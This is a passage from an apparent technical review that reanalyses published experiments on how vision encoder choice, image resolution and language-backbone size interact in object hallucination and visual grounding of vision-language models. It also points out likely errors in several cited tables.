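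In that first round, Gemma 2 with CLIP scored 86.0 with 2 billion parameters and 86.8 with 9 billion, while LLaMA-3.1-8B with CLIP scored 85.1. The gap between the two families at similar size was therefore 1.7 points, about twice the gap between the two Gemma sizes. If Cocchi and colleagues had picked LLaMA as the larger backbone, the score with CLIP would have been 0.8 points lower than with Phi-4 instead of 0.9 points higher. Training Gemma-2-2B with SigLIP2 would complete a two-by-two comparison of encoder and model size within one family.

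### The same comparison with sharper pictures and other captions

The paper includes a partial replication, in which Cocchi and colleagues retrained the CLIP and SigLIP2 models with a multi-scale method. This method enlarges each picture to two and three times the encoder's normal width and cuts the copies into 4 and 9 tiles. The encoder processes the tiles and the original separately, for a total of 14 images. The method then pools the features so that the backbone receives the same number of visual tokens as before, but each token contains three times as many numbers.

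| Picture processing | SigLIP2 minus CLIP, 3.8B | SigLIP2 minus CLIP, 9B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Multi-scale | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

The reversal disappears with sharper images. SigLIP2 then beats CLIP by about half a point on both backbones, so the effects of encoder and backbone look additive, at least to the one decimal place reported.

The multi-scale runs also test another visual upgrade, higher resolution. With Phi-4, it raises the POPE score by 1.0 with CLIP and 0.9 with SigLIP2. With Gemma, the larger model, it lowers the score by 0.7 with CLIP and raises it by 0.6 with SigLIP2. Cocchi and colleagues conclude from their benchmarks in general that higher resolution helps less as the language model grows. The POPE results fit this conclusion, since the average change across the two encoders falls from +0.95 with Phi-4 to −0.05 with Gemma. Most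 of that drop comes from CLIP, where the change is 1.7 points lower with Gemma than with Phi-4, compared with 0.3 points lower for SigLIP2.

Both apparent cases of diminishing returns depend on the single score of 86.8 for CLIP with Gemma. If that score were one point lower, the contrast between encoders would be −0.3 and the contrast for resolution with CLIP would be −0.7. Training that model a second time would be an easy and useful check.

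The poor result for SigLIP2 with Gemma may also be due to chance. Cocchi and colleagues retrained the SigLIP2 models three more times with different captioned pictures in the first training stage but the same number of examples.

| First-stage pictures and captions | SigLIP2, 3.8B | SigLIP2, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA mixture | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| LAION (captions from the web) | 86.8 | 86.9 |
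| Recap (detailed captions written by a model) | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Half LAION, half Recap | 86.6 | 86.7 |

All three alternatives raise the 9B score by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The larger backbone does at least slightly better than the smaller one with each of them, and worse only with the original mixture, which was used in the table of ten. The captions may matter more for the larger model, or the run that scored 86.1 may have been a poor one. Either way, changing the data that trains only the projector shifts the score by about as much as the supposed harm from SigLIP2. Cocchi and colleagues did not retrain the CLIP models on the new captions, so the contrast can't be recalculated with them.

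### Reading text shows a steadier pattern

The same models give quite different results on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. The interaction between encoder and language model accounts for less than a thousandth of the variance across all ten models. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 raises the score by 5.7 points with Phi-4 (from 54.0 to 59.7) and by 6.0 points with Gemma (from 60.7 to 66.7). Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP adds 12.6 points with either language model.

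This is better evidence than the POPE scores because SigLIP2's benefit is large here. If the larger backbone had halved that benefit, the contrast would have been around −3. The observed contrast is +0.3, with a standard error of roughly 1.3. On POPE, SigLIP2 adds only 0.6 points with the small backbone, so halving its benefit would produce a contrast of just −0.3.

TextVQA is a limited test of vision here because the prompt included words that text-recognition software had already read from the picture, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The backbone could sometimes answer from those words without using the encoder. The gains from the encoder were still large, but without the supplied words they might have been larger or depended more on the backbone. TextVQA also measures errors such as misreading a shop sign, which are different from reporting an object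 that isn't there.

Cocchi and colleagues report 13 scores. The gain from replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 is larger with Gemma on six of them and smaller on seven, which is about what one would expect if backbone size made no consistent difference.

### An older experiment with detailed captions

The interaction could differ between long descriptions and yes/no questions, because long descriptions give the language prior more room. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues tested LLaVA with three sizes of language model and, in separate experiments, varied its image resolution. The table shows their results on POPE's "popular" questions and on CCEval, their caption test. The false-alarm rates, d′ and the criterion $c$ are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

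| Backbone | POPE accuracy | False alarms | d′ | $c$ | CCEval: captions with an invented object | CCEval: objects that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 65.1% | 63.4% | 1.17 | −0.93 | 82% | 25.3% |
| 13B | 70.8% | 49.8% | 1.37 | −0.68 | 79% | 23.8% |
| 33B | 72.4% | 45.7% | 1.42 | −0.60 | 82% | 21.8% |

Accuracy rises by 7.4 points from the smallest backbone to the largest, but almost half of that gain comes from a weaker bias toward "yes" answers. With no bias, the same sensitivities (d′) would give accuracies of 72%, 75% and 76%. Most of the improvement in d′ comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the final increase of 0.05 is within the noise.

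The captions barely improve as the language model grows. The share with at least one invented object is the same for the smallest and largest models, and a 3-point difference is not meaningful with only 100 pictures. The share of mentioned objects that are invented falls from 25.3% to 21.8%, but the 33B model also mentions fewer of the objects that are present (31.3%, down from 33.6%), so some of the decline may come from naming fewer objects overall. InstructBLIP improved more clearly, with invented objects falling from 22.3% to 16.7% when its backbone grew from 7B to 13B. Zhai and colleagues reasonably concluded that a larger backbone helps, but only slightly and inconsistently.

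Their resolution experiments are close to a crossed design, since they used the same CLIP encoder with a 13B and a 7B backbone. Each cell gives the percentage of captions with an invented object, then the percentage of objects mentioned that are invented.

| Picture width | 13B backbone | 7B backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 79% / 21.7% | not tested |
| 224 pixels | 74% / 19.3% | 79% / 21.7% |
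| 336 pixels | 64% / 16.0% | 79% / 18.9% |

Raising the input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels cuts the share of faulty captions by 10 points with the 13B backbone and does not change it with the 7B one. That would suggest that resolution and language model size are complementary, the opposite of the LLaVA-MORE result. Even at face value, though, the 10-point difference between the two effects, based on 100 captions, is only a little over one standard error from zero.

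The table also probably contains a mistake. The row for the 7B model at 224 pixels matches the row for the 13B model at 112 pixels in all five figures, including an average caption length of 110.36 words. Two different models would almost never produce identical results, so one row was probably copied from the other. If so, the 7B model's true starting point is unknown. Elsewhere in the paper, LLaVA-7B has 25.3% invented objects after training on one set of instructions and 19.7% after training on a smaller set. If the starting point is 25.3%, higher resolution reduces the share by 6.4 points, about twice the 3.3-point reduction with the 13B backbone. If it is 19.7%, the reduction is only 0.8 points. Whether higher resolution helps the smaller or the larger model more therefore depends on a figure that may not be in the paper.

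### CoSimUE: a reversal behind a small average

*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines which design choices reduce hallucination. For its benchmark, CoSimUE, an image generator edits photographs and people discard the faulty results. Each yes/no question applies to an original picture and an edited one, with opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing would score 25% and always saying yes would score zero.

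The published percentages imply that 338 pairs test co-occurrence and 174 test similarity. In the co-occurrence pairs, an object that the scene makes likely is inserted or removed. The similarity pairs use small edits that could make a model mistake one thing for another. Another 100 questions, such as one about the name of a car's owner, can't be answered from the picture, and they test whether the model's response acknowledges this.

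He and colleagues conclude that parameter count has limited impact, that larger and better-trained language models mainly reduce co-occurrence errors, and that stronger encoders and higher resolution mainly reduce similarity errors. However, their scores also show a large interaction between the encoder and the language model, which they do not address in their comparisons. This interaction matters to developers who want to upgrade the two components separately.

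BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP are related vision-language models, and the paper tests each with two sizes of the Flan-T5 language model, XL (about 3 billion parameters) and XXL (about 11 billion). Because both sizes belong to the same family, the comparison isolates the effect of size unusually well. The paper reports this effect separately for each vision-language model, but combining the similarity scores gives a two-by-two table of vision-language model and Flan-T5 size.

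| Similarity pairs answered correctly | Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-XXL | Effect of the larger backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 43.3% | 31.0% | −12.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 27.5% | 39.1% | +11.6 |
| Effect of changing to InstructBLIP | −15.8 | +8.1 | Contrast: +23.8 |

The larger backbone helped one model by about 12 points and hurt the other by about as much, so the average effect of −0.3 points does not mean that size has little impact. The effect of changing from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP also reverses direction depending on the backbone.

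The paper's comparison of visual components uses only the XXL scores, and it presents their 8.1-point rise as evidence that better visual processing reduces similarity errors. The XL scores fell by 15.8 points, which would presumably have led to the opposite conclusion. InstructBLIP also has extra instruction tuning, so the change isn't purely visual. On the co-occurrence pairs, InstructBLIP was worse with both backbones, by 21.7 points with XL and 8.3 with XXL.

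The similarity contrast is more than three standard errors from zero if each score comes from 174 pairs, but the XL scores probably don't. No whole number of correct answers out of 174 gives 43.28% or 27.52%, while 54 and 68 correct answers give the two XXL scores exactly. He and colleagues may have tested the XL models on a different set of pairs or made an error in the table. Until someone reruns the XL models, the reversal is a good reason to distrust the average but does not adequately support a claim of complementarity.

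LLaVA gives mixed results for size as well. LLaVA-1.6 answered 71.8% of similarity pairs correctly with both Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. LLaVA-1.5 answered 47.7% correctly with the 7B backbone and 35.6% with the 13B one, a 12-point drop that the paper's comparison of sizes omits. This result is also doubtful. The leaderboard lists the 13B model as answering 31.2% of all pairs correctly but giving the same answer to both pictures in 71.1% of them, so it could have got at most 28.9% right.

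The evidence that higher resolution reduces similarity errors is a gain of about 3 points, or roughly five more pairs, in each of two LLaVA models. Both have 7B backbones, so they can't show whether the gain would change with language model size.

He et al. examine joint upgrades, but not the single upgrades needed to interpret them. One version of mPLUG-Owl2, another open vision-language model, has a larger encoder and a Qwen backbone in place of the original LLaMA. It answered 47.1% of similarity pairs correctly, 13.8 points more than the original version. A joint gain is the sum of the two single gains and the interaction contrast, and the paper reports only the total. The encoder and backbone could each have contributed 6.9 points with no interaction, or 2 points each with an interaction of 9.8. The encoder could also have contributed 20 points, with the new backbone reducing the gain.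 The largest gain in the study, about 24 points on similarity pairs between LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, can't be separated either, because resolution and training data improved at the same time.

### Large interactions without a difference in size

*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* pairs each of 70 encoders with three language backbones and is by far the largest of these experiments. All three backbones have between 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the study cannot test the diminishing-returns claim. It is useful as a control because it shows how large the contrasts can be when language model size is nearly constant.

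| Encoder upgrade | POPE, Qwen2.5-1.5B | POPE, Qwen3-1.7B | TextVQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | TextVQA, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L at 224 pixels to SigLIP2 ViT-L at 384 | +0.6 | +4.9 | +8.9 | +12.3 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-G, from 256 to 384 pixels | −6.6 | +3.9 | +10.8 | +9.7 |

The POPE contrasts are 4.4 and 10.5 points, several times the contrast in LLaVA-MORE. If Qwen3-1.7B were a much larger model, either row would look like strong evidence for complementarity.

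Other encoders also show uneven changes. Twenty encoders have both their Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models among the study's 49 best overall. Across these encoders, replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 lowers the POPE score by 0.3 points on average, but the change ranges from −9.7 to +10.4 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Some of this variation may come from how well particular encoders and backbones suit each other. Shifts in yes-bias and unlucky training runs seem at least as likely, because the same two upgrades improved text reading by broadly similar amounts. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would show how much of the variation comes from yes-bias.

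Either explanation weakens the case for a size effect in LLaVA-MORE. Phi-4 and Gemma differ in family as well as size, and switching Qwen generations while keeping size almost constant can produce contrasts much larger than −1.3.

### Related studies of size

Other recent work on the two components either leaves out some combinations of encoder and language model or measures something other than hallucination. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from LLaVA-1.5 and changes one component at a time. Replacing Vicuna-7B with Qwen2-7B improved recognition of fine-grained categories by 7.5 points, and replacing CLIP with a larger, related encoder improved it by 4.5 points, given enough pretraining. It reports no result with both changes, and the two language models are the same size.

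Comparing released models of different sizes does not fill the gap. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models from four families and found 375 cases in which a larger model did worse on a category of question than a smaller one from the same family. They note that models within a family can differ in vision encoder, training data and image processing as well as in the language model. A larger model's failure on a visual task could therefore come from any of these differences.

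Two studies of general ability disagree about whether a larger backbone needs a larger encoder. *NaViL* (2025) defines the best encoder size as the point where doubling the encoder improves the training loss by less than 1% of the loss with the smallest encoder. This size grew steadily with the language model, which suggests that larger backbones can benefit from larger encoders. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), which used a 6.4-billion-parameter backbone for this comparison, a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder did about as well as a 1.7-billion-parameter one at every training budget. The studies use different measures, and an improvement in training loss may be too small to show up in benchmark averages.

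The language backbone can also change the encoder when the two are trained together. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) trained one SigLIP2 encoder inside models with three sizes of language backbone. The larger the backbone, the more closely the encoder's grouping of pictures matched how separate language models group the corresponding text. If a crossed experiment trained the encoder this way, the same starting encoder would become better in the larger model, which could create complementarity through training alone. Cocchi and colleagues ruled this out by freezing the encoder, but many newer models train it.

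### The diminishing-returns claim

For object hallucination, the diminishing-returns claim is unproven. Its best support is the −1.3-point contrast in LLaVA-MORE, which could be due to chance and disappears when the same models are given higher-resolution images. The caption results of Zhai and colleagues and the CoSimUE scores point in the opposite direction, but both include figures that are probably wrong. These results don't rule out an interaction of one or two points on POPE in either direction.

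The evidence supports the usual explanation for the claim less well than the claim itself. If a large backbone compensates for a poor encoder by inferring what it missed, the backbone should help most where the encoder is weakest. In LLaVA-MORE, it helped with CLIP but lowered the score by 1.2 points with the weakest of the five encoders. Chance could account for some of that. POPE may also hide such inferences, because a model that sees a desk and a mouse and guesses that there is a keyboard will be right when the keyboard is there and wrong on an adversarial question when it isn't.

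A better encoder may not always help. Xu and colleagues describe POPE accuracy as rising steadily with the quality of the visual signal, and they gained 2.2 points by switching from CLIP to SigLIP, but they tested only one backbone, Vicuna-7B. In LLaVA-MORE, the corresponding switch gained 0.5 points with the 3.8B backbone and lost 0.7 with the 9B one. The training details differ, but a developer with a 9B model would be wise to test the new encoder before counting on a gain.

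A proper test would pair both CLIP and SigLIP2 with three sizes of one language model and train each pair at least three times. A partial test would take much less work, because Cocchi and colleagues have released their trained models. Anyone could rerun these models, record hits and false alarms separately, and score the answers against the corrected labels from Neuhaus and Hein, which *Mask What Matters* (2026) already uses for the MSCOCO part of POPE. This would show whether the reversal between CLIP and SigLIP2 comes from faulty labels or a bias toward "yes" answers, but only new training runs could show whether it was due to chance.

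## Grounding when the language model or the visual input is scaled

Grounding is a natural test of the complementarity claim, which holds that larger backbones extract more from a good encoder. A language model can often guess whether a desk has a keyboard on it without using the image, but the coordinates of a box around "the woman in the red coat" are much harder to guess, because the backbone has to find her among hundreds of visual tokens.

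### What a smaller backbone loses

Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, trained one design with Qwen3 backbones of 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. All four models started from the same SigLIP encoder and used the same training data. That data included examples of every task in the test, so a low score can't be explained just by the task being new to the model.

Replacing the largest backbone with the smallest cut the grounding score by 48% and the score on NIGHTS, which asks which of two pictures looks more like a third, by 38%. Scores on ScienceQA, which tests school science, and GQA, which asks general questions about photographs, fell only modestly. One might have expected these two to fall more, since a small language model's most obvious weakness is its lack of knowledge.

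Among the other tasks, a smaller backbone tended to hurt performance most where the 8B model did much worse without the picture. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. Suppose the 8B model scores 70% on a task with the picture and 60% without it. A smaller model that guesses nearly as well can't fall far below 60%, however badly it reads the picture. On a task where guessing is useless, the smaller model can fall almost to zero.

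ImageNet classification is an exception. Models score near zero on it without the image, yet even the smallest backbone does very well with it. Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest that this is because the task needs only simple perception and makes up a large part of the training data. A small backbone can apparently use visual features well if it is trained enough on one kind of visual task.

### Perception and reasoning, shrunk separately

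A model can fail a visual question by misreading the picture or by reasoning badly about what it has read. To separate these failures, Endo and Yeung-Levy split the work between two modules. The perception module, a vision-language model, receives the picture and an instruction about what to look for, such as the heights of the bars in a chart, and writes a description. The reasoning module, a text-only Qwen3 model, then answers the question from the description alone. Either module can shrink while the other stays the same size. Qwen3-8B wrote all the instructions, so every perception module received the same ones.

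Shrinking the perception module's backbone from 8B to 0.6B parameters lowered average accuracy by 15 percentage points on tasks from the training mixture and by 7 points on MMStar, a benchmark outside that mixture. Shrinking the reasoning module caused losses of about the same size. Even on questions meant to test logical reasoning, shrinking the perception module lowered accuracy about as much as shrinking the reasoning module did, or more, although it made little difference on mathematics questions.

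Two other model families show the same trend on MMStar. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points when the perception module's backbone shrank from 8B to 2B in InternVL2.5, and by 5.3 points when it shrank from 12B to 4B in Gemma 3.

The test measures perception only through the model's written descriptions. A small backbone might detect all five bars in a chart but leave one out of its description, or describe a sixth that isn't there, and the test would count either as a perception error. Endo and Yeung-Levy also left grounding out of this experiment because they considered grounding purely perceptual. We therefore can't infer from the 15-point loss how much of the 48% fall in grounding comes from perception.

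### Why perception suffers

Endo and Yeung-Levy hypothesize that ordinary training on visual instructions teaches many separate skills, such as reading signs, comparing colours and locating objects. They borrow a theory of scaling in which skills come in discrete units and a smaller model learns fewer of them from the same data.

If so, making the task more uniform should help small backbones. They trained perception modules first on 950,000 captions, then on 382,000 descriptions focused on the details relevant to a question. With an 8B reasoning module, the second step changed accuracy as follows.

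| Perception backbone | Familiar tasks, captions only | Familiar tasks, both steps | MMStar, captions only | MMStar, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 77.6% | 82.8% | 40.4% | 44.0% |
| 1.7B | 80.3% | 84.4% | 44.4% | 49.0% |

Both model sizes improved on every task. The gap between them narrowed from 2.7 points to 1.6 on the familiar tasks, as the hypothesis predicts, but widened from 4.0 to 5.0 on MMStar. Because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions, the small backbones may have benefited from a good teacher model as well as from a more uniform task.

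*SigLIP 2* (2025) provides some independent support by testing how well encoders locate described objects without a large language model. It attaches a six-layer decoder to each frozen encoder and trains the decoder only on RefCOCO and its variants. SigLIP2 beats SigLIP and CLIP by a large margin in this test, so its features contain the location information and a small network can extract it. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so lack of capacity alone is unlikely to be what stops it from drawing boxes. A more plausible reason is that it has to learn everything else as well.

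### The missing second encoder

Endo and Yeung-Levy's results fit the complementarity claim, because larger backbones made better use of the same initial encoder. But they measured the effect of backbone size with only one encoder, and testing for an interaction requires at least two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that grounding accuracy with the good encoder is 75% on the large backbone and 39% on the small one, a relative fall of 48%. A worse encoder scores 55% on the large backbone, so the good encoder adds 20 points. If the worse encoder scores 29% on the small backbone, the good encoder adds only 10 points there, and the claim holds. If it scores 19%, the good encoder adds 20 points on both backbones, and the effects are additive. If it scores 9%, the good encoder adds 30 points on the small backbone but only 20 on the large one, so returns diminish. The good encoder's accuracy falls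 by 48% in all three cases.

The encoder may also have changed. Endo and Yeung-Levy describe the visual representations as fixed, but their recipe fine-tunes all parameters after the projector's first training stage. Some of the 8B model's advantage could therefore come from a better-trained encoder, the effect that *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* points to.

### Backbone size crossed with resolution

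In *PaliGemma 2*, Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024) provide the missing combinations of language model size and visual input for a different visual upgrade, higher image resolution. They joined one SigLIP encoder to Gemma 2 backbones of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and trained each model on images 224 and 448 pixels wide. Doubling the width raises the number of visual tokens from 256 to 1,024. They then fine-tuned every model five times on each task, so the variation between fine-tuning runs can be measured directly.

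In the RefCOCO tests used here, the model outlines the described object and is scored on how well its outline overlaps the true one. The table shows the average score across eight test sets from RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg.

| Picture width | 2B backbone | 9B backbone | 27B backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 70.4 | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| 448 pixels | 73.6 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| Gain from sharper pictures | +3.2 | +2.6 | +2.3 |

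Sharper images help the 9B backbone slightly less than the 2B one, with an interaction contrast of −0.6. The contrast is negative on all eight test sets, ranging from −0.1 to −1.1, and is more than two standard errors from zero on seven of them, based on the variation between fine-tuning runs. This is evidence of slightly diminishing returns rather than complementarity.

The eight sets overlap heavily in content, so they are not independent confirmations. All five runs start from the same pretrained model, so they don't capture variation from pretraining, which may be larger than variation from fine-tuning. Steiner and colleagues chose learning rates at 224 pixels and reused them at 448, where they may have suited one backbone better than another. Both upgrades help on average between 2B and 9B, so the contrast could disappear on a different scoring scale.

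The 27B backbone does worse than the 9B one on every test set at both resolutions. Steiner and colleagues point out that Google trained Gemma 2's 27B model from scratch but trained the two smaller ones by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. A larger backbone therefore doesn't reliably improve grounding, even within one model family.

The contrasts are quite different on other tests of the same models. COCO and DocLayNet are detection tests, in which the model must draw a box around every object in a photograph or every element on a page, respectively. The ChartQA row uses only the human-written questions.

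| Test | Gain from 448 pixels, 2B backbone | Gain, 9B backbone | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO detection | +8.1 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| DocLayNet detection | +15.8 | +13.1 | −2.7 |
| TextVQA | +15.6 | +12.6 | −3.0 |
| ChartQA | +12.0 | +18.0 | +6.0 |

The trends on the two detection tests continue at 896 pixels. Compared with the gains from 224 pixels, the contrast becomes +1.4 on COCO and −3.8 on DocLayNet. The detection scores come without a spread between runs, so the COCO result could be noise.

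The ChartQA contrast is the clearest case of complementarity in these experiments, about ten standard errors from zero when judged by the fine-tuning variation. Answering a question about a chart often means reading several values and then comparing or adding them. A sharper picture makes the values easier to read, but the model needs a capable backbone to use them well. On TextVQA, a larger backbone can sometimes complete a half-legible word on a sign, so it has less to gain from a sharper picture.

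### Encoders compared at one backbone size

In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) started from a LLaVA-1.5 design with a 7B backbone, changed one thing at a time, and tested the resulting models on twelve benchmarks, including RefCOCO and POPE. Among the vision encoders, CLIP and SigLIP did better overall than DINOv2 or an image classifier. Concatenating DINOv2's features with SigLIP's improved scores by 5 to 10% on localization and on the group of harder tests that includes POPE.

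These effects were measured with a 7B backbone, so they don't show whether a 13B one would gain more. The final Prism models come in both sizes, but the main versions also differ from LLaVA-1.5 in training length, training data and language model, so comparing the two families would not isolate the effect of the encoder.

Two of the study's other findings complicate claims about size. Mistral backbones seemed better at localization than Llama-2 backbones of the same size. Karamcheti and colleagues also found that one pass through the training data left their models undertrained, especially on tasks with structured output such as box coordinates. If small backbones need more training to learn to write coordinates, part of the 48% fall in *Downscaling Intelligence* may be due to the length of training.

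*Perception Encoder* (2025) shows that a larger encoder does not necessarily improve grounding. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, MetaCLIP encoders of 0.3 and 1.8 billion parameters average 60.6% and 60.5% on the RefCOCO tests. A differently trained encoder of about 1.8 billion parameters reaches 65.7% with the same image size and number of tokens. The paper's other language model, Qwen2.5-7B, is too close in size to Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the encoder's effect depends on language model size.

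### Does better grounding reduce hallucination?

Teaching a model to locate objects might discourage it from naming objects it can't locate. Several developers had claimed this benefit, mostly based on yes/no questions about MSCOCO images. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, also tested the idea with captions and with images from Objects365, which labels 365 kinds of object and was not in their training data.

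The researchers trained models with and without two kinds of grounding data. Referring expressions teach a model to draw a box around a described object and to describe the object in a given box. Grounded captions include the coordinates of each object in the text. All the models used the same CLIP encoder. The researchers tested three language models and, with one of them, also tried a second projector that condenses the image into 32 vectors. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

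| Backbone | Boxes correct on RefCOCO: expressions only | Boxes correct: both kinds | Invented objects in captions: no grounding data | Invented: expressions only | Invented: both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 65.4% | 71.5% | 14.5% | 12.7% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 67.1% | 73.3% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 61.9% | 73.7% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 12.6% |
| Vicuna-7B, 32 vectors | 30.6% | 42.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 16.7% |

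The captions describe Objects365 pictures, and the last three columns give the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture. Adding grounded captions to the training data made Vicuna's bounding boxes much more accurate but barely changed its hallucination rate. Llama-3 is a partial exception, since its rate fell by 2 points and its captions mentioned at least as many real objects as before. Geigle and colleagues conclude that grounding data has little or no effect on hallucination overall, and this still seems right for models of this size. They caution that grounding data might help if there were more of it or the models were larger.

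In their POPE results, training on referring expressions alone lowered accuracy on random questions by an average of 3.7 points and raised it on adversarial ones by 3.1, an effect that the overall average hides. Both changes appeared in all twelve comparisons, which cover four models and three sets of questions. Making the models less likely to answer yes would produce this pattern, because they would miss more objects that are present but also agree less often that a likely but absent object is there. A paper that reported only the adversarial scores could present this change in bias as a reduction in hallucination.

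Geigle and colleagues also asked the trained models to include bounding boxes in their captions. On Objects365, this lowered the share of invented objects by about 1.1 points on average, but coverage of the objects actually present also fell by 3 points, from about 27%. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends counting such omissions alongside invented objects. On MSCOCO, the share of invented objects barely changed. In one caption, the model invented a woman and drew a box for her. In another, it put a box in the right place but called the rhinoceros inside it an elephant.

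Grounding and hallucination can still improve together when a change helps both. In the last row of the table, the projector with 32 vectors gives far worse boxes and more invented objects, even without any grounding data. It probably loses visual detail that both tasks need. A larger backbone may also help with both. When Steiner and colleagues had people check detailed captions of 100 pictures, 28.4% of sentences from the model with the 2B backbone were unsupported by the picture, compared with 20.3% for the 9B one. That gain is larger than the one Zhai and colleagues found for LLaVA, although unsupported sentences include many errors besides invented objects.

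### Why the interaction can change sign

A simple model shows how the same two upgrades can interact positively in grounding and negatively in questions about whether an object exists. Let $v$ be the probability that the encoder's features contain the necessary detail, $r$ the probability that the backbone reads the detail when it is there, and $g$ the probability of getting the answer right by guessing otherwise. Then

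$$\text{accuracy} = vr + (1-vr)g,$$

and an encoder that raises $v$ by $\Delta v$ raises accuracy by

$$\Delta v \cdot r\,(1-g).$$

A larger backbone raises $r$, which makes a better encoder more useful. It may also change $g$. For a small object in a large picture, a guessed box is almost always wrong, so $g$ is near zero and only $r$ matters. For a yes/no question, $g$ is around 0.5 even if the model answers at random, and it can rise or fall depending on what the backbone has learned about which objects appear together.

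In the following invented example, a better encoder raises $v$ from 0.6 to 0.8, and a larger backbone raises $r$ from 0.7 to 0.9.

| Question | $g$, small backbone | $g$, large backbone | Encoder gain, small | Encoder gain, large | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a box | 0 | 0 | +14.0 | +18.0 | +4.0 |
| Does it exist? (context helps) | 0.5 | 0.7 | +7.0 | +5.4 | −1.6 |
| Does it exist? (context misleads) | 0.5 | 0.3 | +7.0 | +12.6 | +5.6 |

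Existence questions can therefore produce a contrast of either sign, depending on whether the images match the backbone's priors. Yes-bias can have the same effect on these questions, whereas RefCOCO questions always refer to an object in the image.

POPE may also require too little visual detail for a better encoder to matter much. In one LLaVA-1.5 setup, *OpenVision* (2025) reports a POPE score of 83.9 with images 84 pixels wide, 86.4 at 224 pixels and 87.2 at 336. If tiny images are enough to answer most questions, improving the encoder or the language model can raise the score only a little, and small shifts in bias can determine whether the interaction between them appears positive or negative.

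The simple model predicts complementarity for grounding, but RefCOCO in PaliGemma 2 shows slightly diminishing returns, possibly because $r$ also depends on the quality of the features. A large backbone may still recognise the woman in the red coat from a blurry patch that a small backbone can't use, so a sharper picture helps the small backbone more. Guessing is also easier than the model assumes when a picture contains only two people and the description must refer to one of them.

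### The complementarity claim

The complementarity claim does not hold as a general rule for grounding. Larger language models often extract more information from the same visual input, but in the best comparison that varies both model size and image sharpness, they gain slightly less from sharper images than smaller models do. The claim is better supported on tasks that require several steps after reading the image, such as ChartQA, but these tasks are not closely related to object hallucination.

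PaliGemma 2's results might not hold for smaller language models, because its smallest backbone has 2 billion parameters. Much of the loss in *Downscaling Intelligence* could come from going below that size. A 0.6B backbone might be unable to use a better encoder's extra detail even if a 2B one can. Retraining Endo and Yeung-Levy's four Qwen3 sizes with SigLIP2, while keeping both encoders frozen, would test this directly, since SigLIP2's features are known to contain more usable information about location.

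## Whether larger language models override the image more often

Box-drawing tests reveal little about override, because the text alone rarely suggests a particular box. The override claim needs questions for which the language prior supplies a definite wrong answer, such as the number of dwarfs around Snow White. It says that larger language backbones override visual evidence more often because their priors are stronger, and it rests on four premises:

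1. When the model answers wrongly, the encoder's features usually contain the right answer.
2. The wrong answer is the one the language prior favours.
3. The prior has more influence on the answer as the backbone grows.
4. Larger backbones don't make up for this by reading the image better.

Override happens only if the first two hold for some errors, and it becomes more common with size only if the third also holds. The fourth matters for explaining why a larger model would hallucinate more overall. Most published work is about the first two.

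### Whether the features contain the right answer

Ren and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder alone on the random POPE questions that the full model had answered wrongly. They turned each question into a phrase like "A photo of a [object]" and used CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar the phrase was to the picture. CLIP was right on 83.0% of the questions, with a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. They concluded that the encoder can detect objects in these cases and that hallucination comes mainly from the language side.

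The 83% looks much weaker next to the precision and recall. Let $\pi$ be the share of these questions whose object is present, $R$ the recall, $P$ the precision and $A$ the accuracy. CLIP's errors are the present objects it missed plus the absent ones it accepted:

$$(1-R)\,\pi + R\,\pi\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right) = 1-A.$$

Solving this gives $\pi \approx 0.82$, so about 82% of LLaVA's errors were failures to notice an object that was there. A program that always said yes would have correctly answered 82% of the questions LLaVA got wrong. The precision and recall that Ren and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B itself give nearly the same share, with about 408 missed objects and 93 invented ones among 3,000 questions.

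Only the 93 are object hallucinations in the sense used here. By the same arithmetic, CLIP was right on about 15% of them, or roughly 14. On the other 79 or so, CLIP made the same mistake as the full model, which suggests that the picture's features resembled the absent object. For invented objects, the experiment therefore supports a visual cause more than it supports override.

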